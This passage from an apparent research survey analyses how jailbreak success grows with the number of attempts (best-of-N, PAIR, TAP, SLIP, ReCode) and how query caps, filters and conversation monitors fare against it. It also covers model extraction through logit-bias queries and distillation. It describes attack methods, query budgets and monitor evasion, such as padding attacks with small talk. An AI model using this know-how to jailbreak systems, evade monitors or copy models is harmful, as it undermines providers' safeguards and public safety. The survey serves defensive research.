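In the simplest case, α and β are both 1 and every value of p is equally common. The average failure rate is then exactly 1/(N + 1), so 99 attempts leave 1% of requests unbroken. For a single request with p = 0.5, the chance of failing 99 times in a row is about one in 10^30.

When the failure rate is small, −log(ASR@N) nearly equals 1 − ASR@N. The α of the Beta distribution then corresponds to the b that Hughes and colleagues fitted, and C to their a. Other distributions of p can produce the same power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears if the density of p behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. The hardest requests, those with p near zero, therefore determine how success grows at large N.

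This also explains an exception in the best-of-N data. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, success rose faster than a power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the program could break every request to that model within its budget, so no nearly unbreakable requests slowed the rise in the average success rate.

### Which requests a cap protects

The average hides very different effects on individual requests. Suppose a provider lowers its cap from 1,000 attempts to 100:

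| Chance per attempt (p) | Success within 1,000 attempts | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 99.4% |
| 0.001 | 63% | 10% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 0.1% |

The cap hardly affects the easy request, because the attacker would usually succeed within a few dozen attempts anyway. It greatly lowers the attacker's chance of success on the request with p = 0.001. The attacker was already fairly unlikely to succeed on the hardest request, but the lower cap still cuts that chance tenfold.

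Different models largely share the same hard requests. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts they took, and for most pairs of models the rankings had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical order. ASR@N counts every request equally, whether the answer would help someone commit a petty fraud or make a weapon, so a cap is more useful than the average suggests if the most dangerous requests are also the hardest, and less useful if they are easy.

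### Predicting success from a small sample

A provider choosing a cap would like to know the success rate at 1,000 attempts without making 1,000 attempts at every test request. Feng and colleagues developed a method for this, called SABER, from the Beta calculation. It has three steps:

1. Make n attempts at each request, for example 100, and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most likely.
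3. Start from the measured success rate at n attempts and extend the curve to N.

The last step uses the formula

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 40% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, increasing the attempts to 1,000 should multiply the failure rate by 0.1^0.5, or about 0.32. That leaves about 13% of requests unbroken.

SABER's second step allows for the possibility that a request with no successes in 100 attempts has a small but nonzero p and the attacker was unlucky. If we instead estimated each request's p from its own successes and put the result into the independent-attempts formula, this request would get p = 0, and the forecast would be that it never succeeds, however many attempts the attacker makes.

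The researchers tested both approaches on the 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true success rates. When predicting the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts, SABER had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler approach. In the attack on GPT-4.1 mini that used random text changes, the true rate was 92.6% according to one judge, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler approach predicted 77.2%. Across the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, SABER's largest average error was about 6 points, and it underestimated the rate more often than it overestimated it.

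The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. For random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted that 466 attempts would break 95% of the requests, and the true number was 484. This estimate would help a provider choose between a cap of 100 and 500 attempts.

The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. Since the failure rate falls as N^(−α), a small α means slow growth, although Feng and colleagues state the reverse at one point. On GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that adds a machine-written ending to the prompt did better than random text changes on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a provider that tested only single attempts would have misjudged which attack was the greater threat over repeated attempts.

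A Beta distribution doesn't always describe the requests well; it passed statistical tests in nine of the twelve combinations. It also assumes that no request has a p of exactly zero, so the success rate must eventually approach 100%. Feng and colleagues offer a variant in which a share π of requests is unbreakable by the attack, and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also uses a curve that levels off, but plots it against the attacker's computing power instead of the number of attempts.

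*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. Biroli attacked five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using 400 requests in the main tests and up to 10,000 random variations of each. In a detailed test on one of the smaller models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, whereas a power law would keep it fixed. Biroli explains this with a log-normal distribution for p, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. Such a distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the attacker succeeds on all of them sooner.

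Biroli's curve, fitted to the first 100 variations, predicted the failure rate at larger N on two models to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta curve was off by a factor of 1.7 on one and about 2 on the other. If Biroli is right, forecasts based on a fixed power law understate what an attacker can do with a very large number of attempts. But most of his experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which customers of a hosted model can't do. The overall pattern did also hold for random changes to characters. In the published rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, b barely changes, from 0.28 between 100 and 1,000 attempts to 0.27 between 1,000 and 10,000. The change may become visible only once an attacker has broken nearly all the requests.

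### When growth becomes exponential

Some attacks change the shape of the curve. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) compared plain harmful requests with requests that included a string of text crafted by one of two existing automated methods, GCG or AutoDAN. They sampled many answers to each prompt from open models in the Llama and OLMo families and used another model, Mistral 7B, as the judge.

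Without the added string, the failure rate after k answers fell roughly as a power law:

1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν).

With a sufficiently effective string, it gained an exponential factor:

1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

ν plays the same role as α above. The new parameter μ depends on the safest prompts. If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If every prompt has at least some positive minimum chance of producing a harmful answer, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

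For example, suppose the crafted string gives every request at least a 1% chance of success per answer. The exponential factor is then 0.99^k, which is 0.37 after 100 answers and 0.00004 after 1,000. A cap of 1,000 would therefore stop almost none of these requests, whereas a cap of 10 would still stop most attempts on the hardest ones. The range of useful caps is much narrower than under a power law.

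The formulas assume that repeated answers to the same prompt are independent and that the share of prompts near the safest end of the range follows a power law with exponent ν. Halder and colleagues also built a simplified model of how a crafted prompt could cause the change, based on the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets with many possible stable arrangements. In this model, an answer is a sequence of +1s and −1s, and answers cluster in "basins" of similar, likely sequences. Some basins are labeled unsafe, and a crafted prompt adds a bias towards them. A weak bias leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, but a strong one gives every prompt at least some minimum chance of landing in an unsafe basin. The model offers a plausible mechanism, but real language models are far more complicated.

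The crafted string's effect also depended on the target model. Success grew much faster with repeated attempts when the string was used on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. On a stronger OpenAI model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, success with the string still roughly followed a power law. Better safety training may have made that model refuse some requests almost every time.

Biroli thinks that apparent exponential growth can come from the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once an attacker has broken nearly all the others, the remaining failures come from that one. For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. In his data, the change to exponential growth came later when he included more requests, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation for Llama 3 8B. His experiments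 used random variations, so they don't rule out a real effect from crafted strings, but researchers need large test sets to distinguish that effect from one caused by test set size.

An unreliable judge could create the same pattern, because occasional false alarms give every request a minimum apparent p. In a blind check of answers from one of Biroli's models, people agreed with only 14% of the "harmful" verdicts from his main automated judge, compared with 79% for a stricter one. He repeated his analysis with the stricter judge for two of the models and still found a changing exponent, but the success rates were much lower.

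### Whether defenses lower the curve or change its slope

When p is small, a filter that divides every request's p by ten forces an attacker to make about ten times as many attempts. The whole curve moves to the right, and its slope stays the same.

A defense that reduces p most on the hard requests flattens the curve. If α falls from 0.4 to 0.2, halving the failure rate takes 32 times as many attempts instead of about 6 times as many. If a defense reduces p to zero on some requests, no number of attempts will succeed on them.

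| What the defense does to p | Effect on the curve | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Divides every p by the same number | Moves right with the same slope | Needs that many times more attempts |
| Reduces small values of p most | Becomes flatter | Needs many more attempts for the hard requests |
| Reduces some values of p to zero | Levels off below 100% | Can't break those requests by repetition |

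The slope also affects how much a cap adds to other defenses. At α = 1, a tenfold cut in attempts multiplies the attacker's failure rate by ten, as long as the attack would still succeed on most requests under the lower cap. At α = 0.2, the same cut multiplies it by only 1.6. A cap is therefore most useful on a steep curve, if the provider sets it low enough to stop the attacker before success becomes likely. It helps less on a flat curve, because the attack succeeds early on most of the requests where it succeeds at all.

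The roughly similar slopes in the best-of-N study suggest that differences between models mostly affect the curve's height. But the study compared different models, not the same model with and without a defense. One was a Llama 3 model trained with circuit breakers, which are meant to interrupt a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. After 10,000 attempts, the attack success rate was 52% on this model and 94% on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Either a lower curve or a flatter one could explain that gap. The order in which jailbreaks succeeded on different requests was also less similar to the order for other models, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, so circuit breakers probably don't just reduce every request's chance of success per attempt, p, by the same factor.

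Attackers can also change the curve by adjusting the attack. Hughes and colleagues found a steeper slope when they randomly changed a request's text than when they repeated it unchanged. In another test, they preceded each request with many examples of a model complying with harmful requests, which cut the attempts needed to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. Against Cygnet, a commercial model with circuit breakers and other undisclosed defenses, the standard attack succeeded on only 5% of requests. When they added instructions to copy the request's odd formatting in the answer, the rate rose to 67%, or 86% according to a figure caption in the same paper. A defense that works well against one version of an attack may therefore do little against a modified version.

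In Feng and colleagues' results, the slope varied widely with the combination of attack and model. Their machine-written endings had an α of about 0.16 against GPT-4.1 mini but 1.44 against Llama 3.1 8B, possibly because the program that wrote the endings had trained on a close relative of the Llama model.

Biroli's comparison of a model before and after safety training is more direct. A typical request had about a one in two chance of success per attempt against the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, and about a one in eighty chance against the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Success rates also varied much more between requests after training, so the curve changed in shape as well as height. Biroli calculates that wider variation leaves more easy requests for an attacker with a small budget, but protects better against one with a large budget. The comparison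 is imperfect because he adjusted the amount of noise for each model.

Filters that check the prompt or the answer are a more obvious candidate for changing the slope. In the online discussion, Hughes and colleagues said they expected such filters to change the slope significantly and planned to test this. *LIAR* (2024) argues that a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, could easily catch best-of-N's garbled prompts. Such a filter might bring p close to zero for that attack, but it wouldn't help much against attacks written in ordinary sentences.

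Even a large measured improvement may not show which kind of change a defense made. *SecPO* (2026), a training method against prompt injection, cut success rates on Qwen3.6 27B about tenfold and also increased the effort each successful attack required. But a defense that only divided every p by ten would also increase the effort per success.

To settle the question for a particular defense, researchers would have to run the same attack on the same model and requests with the defense on and off, then compare p for each request. They would need to continue after the first success, because one success gives only a rough estimate of p. If the defense reduced p by about the same factor for every request, it would only have lowered the curve. A larger reduction for the hard requests would mean that it also changed the slope.

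The test would take many queries. If 10,000 attempts at a request all fail, the result rules out values of p above about 0.0003 with 95% confidence, but p could still be 0.0001 or zero. The test would also need several hundred requests, human checks of the answers, and at least one attack that uses fluent text. With 400 requests and 10,000 attempts per request in each of two conditions, it would take 8 million queries per attack. Biroli says he couldn't repeat his work on leading commercial models because he lacked the computing power and their terms of service forbade it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run the test on their own servers, where they can turn each defense on or off separately.

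## How few queries a guided jailbreak search needs

Unlike best-of-N, a guided search uses the target's refusals to improve later attempts. Another language model writes each attempt after receiving the target's last answer and a score for it.

### How the search uses refusals

Chao and colleagues introduced the best-known guided search, PAIR, in 2023, in a paper whose title promised jailbreaks "in Twenty Queries". Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, run it as a loop:

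1. The program sends a prompt to the target model.
2. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether the answer is harmful.
3. If it isn't, the attacking model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new prompt.
4. The loop repeats until an attempt succeeds or the query budget runs out.

Only the first step requires queries to the provider. The attacking model and the judge can both run on the attacker's own machine, and Ehghaghi and colleagues used small open models for both.

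Later in 2023, Mehrotra and colleagues published TAP, which replaces the single line of revisions with a tree. Promising prompts branch into several new versions, and an evaluating model prunes the weak ones.

PAIR and TAP now serve mainly as baselines for newer attacks. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave each attack ten queries per request against Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's lighter commercial models. PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests and TAP on 15%. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) also found that older attacks often do much worse on leading commercial models. However, its own attack succeeded far more often on those models and used fewer tokens than PAIR.

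### Success rates at 5 to 100 queries

Tan and colleagues designed their search, JSB, around a more informative judge, which rates whether an answer engages with the request and how relevant, specific and complete it is. Six lines of attack run in parallel. When an answer engages with the request but lacks detail, the attacking model tries to get more detail. A line that stops improving switches to another strategy, and once it has tried them all, it restarts from the best attempt so far.

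They tested JSB on 100 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and used a separate classifier to judge the final answers. On five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024, the average success rate was 84.4% within 10 queries and 86.8% within 40. On Claude Haiku 5.5, it was 14% within 5 queries, 19% within 10 and 31% within 40. Lowering a cap from 40 queries to 5 would therefore prevent more than half of the successes on Haiku, but lowering it from 40 to 10 would barely protect the open models.

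The Haiku figures fit the power law from the best-of-N experiments. A curve through the rates at 5 and 40 queries has b ≈ 0.25 and predicts 19% at 10 queries, matching the measured rate. If the success rate kept following this curve, JSB would need about 330 queries per request to break half the requests. This is a rough extrapolation from 100 requests, and a search that learns from earlier queries may not stay on the curve.

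*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 100 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. Its program evolves an invented conversation that leads up to the harmful request, and sends the whole conversation as one query. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b graded the answers from 0 to 5, where 4 means nearly complete instructions and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow.

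| Target | Score of 4 or 5 within 10, 50 and 100 attempts | Score of 5 within 10, 50 and 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100%, 100%, 100% | 62%, 88%, 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96%, 100%, 100% | 36%, 68%, 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76%, 96%, 100% | 48%, 78%, 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40%, 74%, 90% | 28%, 46%, 72% |

If a score of 4 counts as success, ten attempts are almost enough for the Qwen and Llama models, while success against the two gpt-oss models rises most between 10 and 50. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that large budgets are often inefficient. But under the stricter standard, the share of requests that yielded a full guide on gpt-oss-120b rose by 18 points between 10 and 50 attempts and by 26 points between 50 and 100. On Llama 3.1 70B, a cap of 10 attempts would have cut that share from 90% to 36%. So a cap can limit how complete the attacker's answer is even when it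 can't prevent a partly useful one. The judge that graded the results also guided the search, so the search program may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

*Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIP, a program that searches for jailbreaks without an attacking model. It uses the target's answers to move a conversation towards the forbidden request in small steps. Across eleven models and the 520 AdvBench requests, SLIP succeeded 94.7% of the time and took an average of 7.9 queries per success. Three models judged the answers by majority vote, and human reviewers confirmed 94.2% of a sample of 120 successes. SLIP took 5.1 queries per success against GPT-5.1, with a success rate of 98.6%, and 22.6 against Claude Opus 4.5, with a success rate of 61.4%.

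These averages leave out failed searches. Taken literally, the published pseudocode lets each conversation branch into six, three levels deep, so a search that never succeeds could send more than a thousand queries before it ends. Attackers can't know in advance which requests will fail, so the average understates how many queries they need for a hard target like Opus.

### Learning from refusals or writing better prompts

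*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) compared eleven attacks under the same limits on queries to the target. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of 200 HarmBench requests after 5 queries, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N. After 100 queries, best-of-N had succeeded on 96% and TAP on 91.5%. Guiding the search therefore helped most when the query limit was low.

They then tested several attacks on newer commercial models, allowing each attack 20 queries per request. The 100 requests came from JailbreakBench, another public collection, and GPT-4o judged the results.

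| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

ReCode is their own attack. For each attempt, an attacking model rewrites the request once in less alarming language, and a program adds random changes and a fixed type of disguise. PAIR instead refines one prompt over many rounds. ReCode's lead over TAP suggests that skilful rewriting can save more queries than studying refusals. On Sonnet 4.6, ReCode did even better without the disguise, at 57%, perhaps because that model recognises it.

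Refusals also differ in how much they reveal. AutoDAN-Turbo, a search that picks its next strategy based on the target's answer, succeeded on 92% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B within 100 queries but only 16% against gpt-oss-120b. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models' refusals are so uniform that the search can learn little from them. A provider could slow this kind of search by always refusing in the same words, but honest customers would then get no explanation of what was wrong with their request.

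Some attacks hardly need a search. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes one aimed at models that can call software functions. The attack averaged 1.48 queries per request on one test set and 1.37 on another.

### Transfer from open models

An attacker can run thousands of attempts against a downloaded open-weight model and then try the finished attack on a commercial one. Only the trial counts against the commercial provider's query budget, and it uses one query.

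Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 attacks that had received the top score against gpt-oss-120b and sent each one, unchanged, to five commercial models. The share that scored at least 4 was 90% on GPT-4o mini, 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates cover only requests that the open model had already answered in full, so they probably overstate the success rate on HarmBench as a whole. Even so, a query cap would not stop an attacker in the 70% of these cases where GPT-5 gives a usable answer on the first try. On Opus, five such attacks on one request would have about a 62% chance of at least one success if their outcomes were independent, but when one attack fails on a request, others are likely to fail too.

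How well an attack transfers depends on the open model it was developed on. Attacks developed on gpt-oss-120b worked on the three other open models 46% to 72% of the time, whereas attacks developed on those models worked on gpt-oss-120b only 2% to 24% of the time. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG, which needs access to a model's internals, to craft strings of text on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The strings worked on only 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B, and further optimisation on the small model didn't raise the rate. Providers whose models refuse more reliably than any open model have some protection against transferred attacks, but this protection shrinks as open models improve and become better practice targets.

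### Reusing one jailbreak for many requests

A universal jailbreak is a method that works on almost any harmful request, so the attacker only has to search once. If finding one takes 10,000 queries and the attacker then uses it for 1,000 requests, the search adds an average of only ten queries per request. A query cap can interfere with the search but does almost nothing afterwards, when each request takes a query or two. If the provider finds the flaw and fixes it, the attacker has to search again.

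Universal jailbreaks can be very hard to find. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), people spent 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers, and found one. Later attacks have been more successful. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a jailbreak that got at least 92% of 25 harmful requests past the filter on each of three Claude models.

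A less ambitious attacker can collect jailbreaks that other people have found. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested 70 of them on 15 models, using an algorithm that learns which ones to try. Sixteen of the jailbreaks had an average success rate of at least 60%. At 60% per attempt, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 94% of the time. The people who discovered the jailbreaks already made the queries needed to find them, possibly on models that developers have since replaced.

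### Why published query counts disagree

The same attack on the same model can have very different success rates in different studies. TAP broke 6.3% of AdvBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' experiments, but 69% within ten queries in Tan and colleagues'. PAIR with ten queries broke 57% of requests on Qwen2.5 7B according to Tan and colleagues and 97% according to Ehghaghi and colleagues, who used a different attacking model, test set and judge.

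The choice of judge alone can account for a gap this large. When Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR against Llama 2, its success rate was 88% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, 60% by a trained classifier, and 8% by a language model. An attack that translated requests into less common languages scored 96% by the first method and 2.7% by the last, averaged over three models. In a sample of 50 answers to that attack, 31 only translated the request back into English. The number of attempts also matters. Changing it and the number of parallel searches reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

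Researchers also count different things as queries. Kulshreshtha and colleagues compare SLIP's 7.9 queries with 35.3 for PAIR and 26.4 for TAP, but the figures for PAIR and TAP include calls to the attacking model, which the target's provider never sees. Counting calls to the judge, which the 7.9 leaves out, SLIP takes about 41 calls per success with one judge and 104 with three. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 7.9 includes calls to a small model that repairs formatting. A provider setting a cap needs the number of queries to the target, while the total determines what the attacker pays. The paper by He and colleagues reports calls to the target and to the attacking model separately, and counts every answer from the target, including refusals and warm-up attempts.

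The number of queries an attack appears to need also depends on its stopping rule. Tan and colleagues' search ends when the judge's score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it averaged 6.7 queries and succeeded on 83.2% of requests on the open models. With a threshold of 0.8, it averaged 13 queries and succeeded on 90.6%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the average to 22.3 queries but did not improve the success rate.

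Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the attacker's total computation instead. GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR to break half the HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5 7B. This measure is useful for estimating an attacker's costs, but not for choosing a query cap.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a success rate that penalises repeated queries, because each one gives the provider another opportunity to notice the attack. Every request gets the score

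max(0, S − c × (K/N)²),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of queries after the first, and N is the most the attack may use. They set the penalty c to 0.2 and average the scores over all requests. A success on the first query counts as 1, and one that uses the whole budget counts as 0.8.

The test of the metric used JailbreakBench and three open models of 7 billion parameters. The metric lowered PAIR's success rates from 17%, 31% and 60% to 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each adjusted figure is exactly four fifths of the original, so every successful PAIR attack received the full penalty. The scores can't show how quickly PAIR succeeds, because the experiment ran it for all 20 rounds even when an earlier attempt might have worked. The formula also compares each attack's query count with that attack's own maximum, so using 20 queries out of 20 receives the same penalty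 as using 250 out of 250. A plain curve of success against queries to the target is more useful for choosing a cap.

### How low a cap would have to be

On weaker models, no practical query cap would stop these attacks. He et al. found that a single fixed template, without any search, jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B on the first attempt for 62% of requests.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resist simple attacks much better, but ReCode still breaks them quickly. It averaged 7.2 queries per request on GPT-5, counting each failure as the full 20. Excluding failures, it averaged about five queries per success on GPT-5, a little over four on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between seven and eight on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A cap of ten attempts per request would probably still allow most of these successes. To stop most of them, a provider would have to allow fewer than five attempts.

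A cap would help most with Claude Haiku 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Reducing the attempts from 100 to 10 would have cut the success rate on gpt-oss-120b from 90% to 40%. Haiku's curve implies that the first query would succeed for about 5% of requests, so even a cap of one query would leave some risk. Tan and colleagues tested only lightweight commercial models, and a company's larger models may behave differently.

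Models are also much easier to jailbreak for some kinds of request than for others. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that breaking a small Qwen model that had extra safety training took about five times as much computing for harassment and bullying, the hardest category, as for cybercrime, the easiest. If other models follow this pattern, a query cap gives the least protection against cybercrime requests, where an answer could do considerable damage.

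Users wouldn't tolerate a cap of five or ten messages if it applied to everything they sent. Someone revising a job application may send ten in one sitting, and a coding tool can send that many while fixing a single bug. SLIP's five queries to GPT-5.1 would look like a short conversation. Invented conversations are even harder to limit by length, because the whole exchange arrives as one query.

A workable cap would have to count only suspicious queries, which the provider must first recognise. Guided attacks use fairly natural language. In a test on Qwen2.5 7B, a perplexity filter set to pass ordinary AdvBench requests stopped none of JSB's successful prompts. A filter that checked the answers cut JSB's success rate from 86% to 28%, and one built on JSB's own judge cut it to 1%. But Tan and colleagues applied these filters only after the search had finished, so the attacker could not adapt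 to them.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried monitoring whole conversations for a gradual drift towards harmful subjects. Their monitor detected 76% of SLIP attacks on GPT-5.1 while flagging at most 5% of harmless conversations. Adding small talk between the steps of the attack raised its success rate under the monitor from 26% to 43%, but about doubled the number of queries it needed. At a 5% false alarm rate, a customer who has twenty harmless conversations a month would trigger about one false alarm a month. The provider therefore couldn't reasonably suspend people after a single alarm, and a search that takes only five queries may succeed before there is a second.

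## How many queries it takes to copy a model

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on what they want to copy. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between recovering a model's parameters, reproducing its behaviour on one task, and reproducing its general abilities. In 2016, a few dozen queries were enough to recover every parameter of some small classifiers of the kind companies hosted online. Copying one skill of a large language model can take hundreds or thousands of queries. For general ability, published figures range from about a thousand examples to many millions, and much of the argument about query limits depends on where in that range the true number falls.

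### Solving for the parameters of a small model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that an attacker could treat a model's answers as equations. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a classifier that takes d numbers describing a case, such as an applicant's age and income. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant β and turns the total into a probability:

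f(x) = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The hosting services returned this probability, called a confidence score, along with the yes-or-no answer. Reversing σ gives

w·x + β = ln[f(x) / (1 − f(x))].

Each answer is therefore a linear equation in the d weights and β. With d + 1 unknowns, the attacker needs d + 1 answers, as long as none of the inputs is redundant.

If there is only one feature, two queries are enough. Suppose the model returns 0.27 for x = 0 and 0.73 for x = 1. The first answer gives β ≈ ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1. The second gives w + β ≈ 1, so w ≈ 2. The attacker can then work out the answer for any other input without another query. For example, at x = 2 the model would return σ(3), or about 0.95.

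On the data sets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries depends only on d, not on how many records the model was trained on. A cap low enough to prevent the attack would have made the service useless to paying customers.

Small neural networks took more queries to copy. For one with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test cases, and 11,125 queries raised the agreement to 99.96%. Without confidence scores, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, because a label alone reveals only which side of a boundary the input is on.

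### Recovering a language model's last layer

Exact methods like these don't work on a whole large language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a model takes tokens as input instead of continuous numbers, contains components that the older attacks can't handle, and is orders of magnitude larger than any model extracted before. The paper does present a way to recover the last layer.

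A language model turns a prompt p into a hidden state g(p), a list of h numbers, where h is called the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit:

z = W·g(p).

A final step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The first Llama models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths of 4,096 to 8,192.

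Every logit vector is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, where h is the model's width. If the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, each vector contains 32,000 numbers, but the vectors vary in only 4,096 independent directions. Once an attacker has collected vectors for h random prompts, each new vector is a combination of those already collected, so counting the independent vectors gives the width. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the count came to 2,047.

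The same vectors also reveal the layer's weights W up to an unknown h × h matrix G, because they span the same space as the columns of W. A standard factorisation of the vectors gives W·G. The attacker can't determine G, because different earlier layers could cancel its effect and leave every answer unchanged.

No company returned all the logits, but OpenAI returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could therefore bring four new tokens into the top five with each query. A model with a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 1,024 × 50,000 / 4, or 12.8 million, queries. OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the widths.

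| OpenAI model | Finding the width | Recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | Under 2 million queries, $1 | Under 20 million queries, $4 |
| babbage | Under 4 million, $2 | Under 40 million, $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Under 40 million, $200 | Under 400 million, $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Under 40 million, $800 | Under 400 million, $8,000 (estimate) |

The queries were cheap because each used only a few tokens, so a limit on requests would hinder this attack more than a limit on spending. OpenAI now allows a customer who has bought $5 of credit to make 5,000 requests a minute. At that rate, 20 million queries would take nearly three days and 400 million about eight weeks.

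OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, either to block the attack or to make it more expensive. One defense the researchers suggested was to stop customers from adjusting token scores and viewing probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. They also considered a cap on score adjustments for any one prompt. An attacker could divide the work between accounts, so to enforce the cap a provider would have to keep a joint record of all its customers' prompts, which would be a privacy risk.

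The stolen layer has little immediate use. It reveals the model's width, which gives some idea of its total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. A rival who wants a working model has to copy the original's behaviour instead.

### Copying one skill

A student model that already handles language well may need very few examples to learn a narrow task. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) trained small models on larger models' summaries of court opinions. Training on just ten documents significantly improved how much of the legal argument the small models' summaries covered. With the open model Qwen3 14B as the teacher, the gains were marginal beyond 100 documents and had nearly stopped by 1,000. With GPT-5 mini as the teacher, coverage fell at 100 documents and only partly recovered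 at 1,000.

An attacker can also copy just a model's ability to grade answers. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models with one to two billion parameters to reproduce the verdicts of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models on answer quality. The method is meant for budgets of roughly 300 to 2,000 queries. At best, the trained models reached 87% accuracy when choosing the better of two answers, 73% when scoring answers and 72% when ranking several.

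An ordinary customer could send 2,000 queries in an afternoon. A cap on total queries therefore gives almost no protection against copying a narrow skill, unless the cap is so low that it also stops most businesses from using the model.

### From a thousand examples to 800,000

In early 2025, reasoning also began to look easy to copy from a small number of examples. s1 trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The resulting model did better on competition mathematics than o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. s1 chose the 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for their quality, difficulty and variety, and training on the whole pool did not substantially improve the results further. LIMO, a similar project, used 817 examples.

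DeepSeek used far more data when it distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the training set had 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. The students started from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. Their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, were:

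| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten points of R1 on all three tests, while the smallest kept little more than a third of R1's AIME score. Epoch AI found that a developer who didn't use distillation would need several times as much pretraining compute to match the students on GPQA, and orders of magnitude more to match them on MATH. Because the saving varies so much between tests, Epoch AI warns against treating either figure as the gain in general ability.

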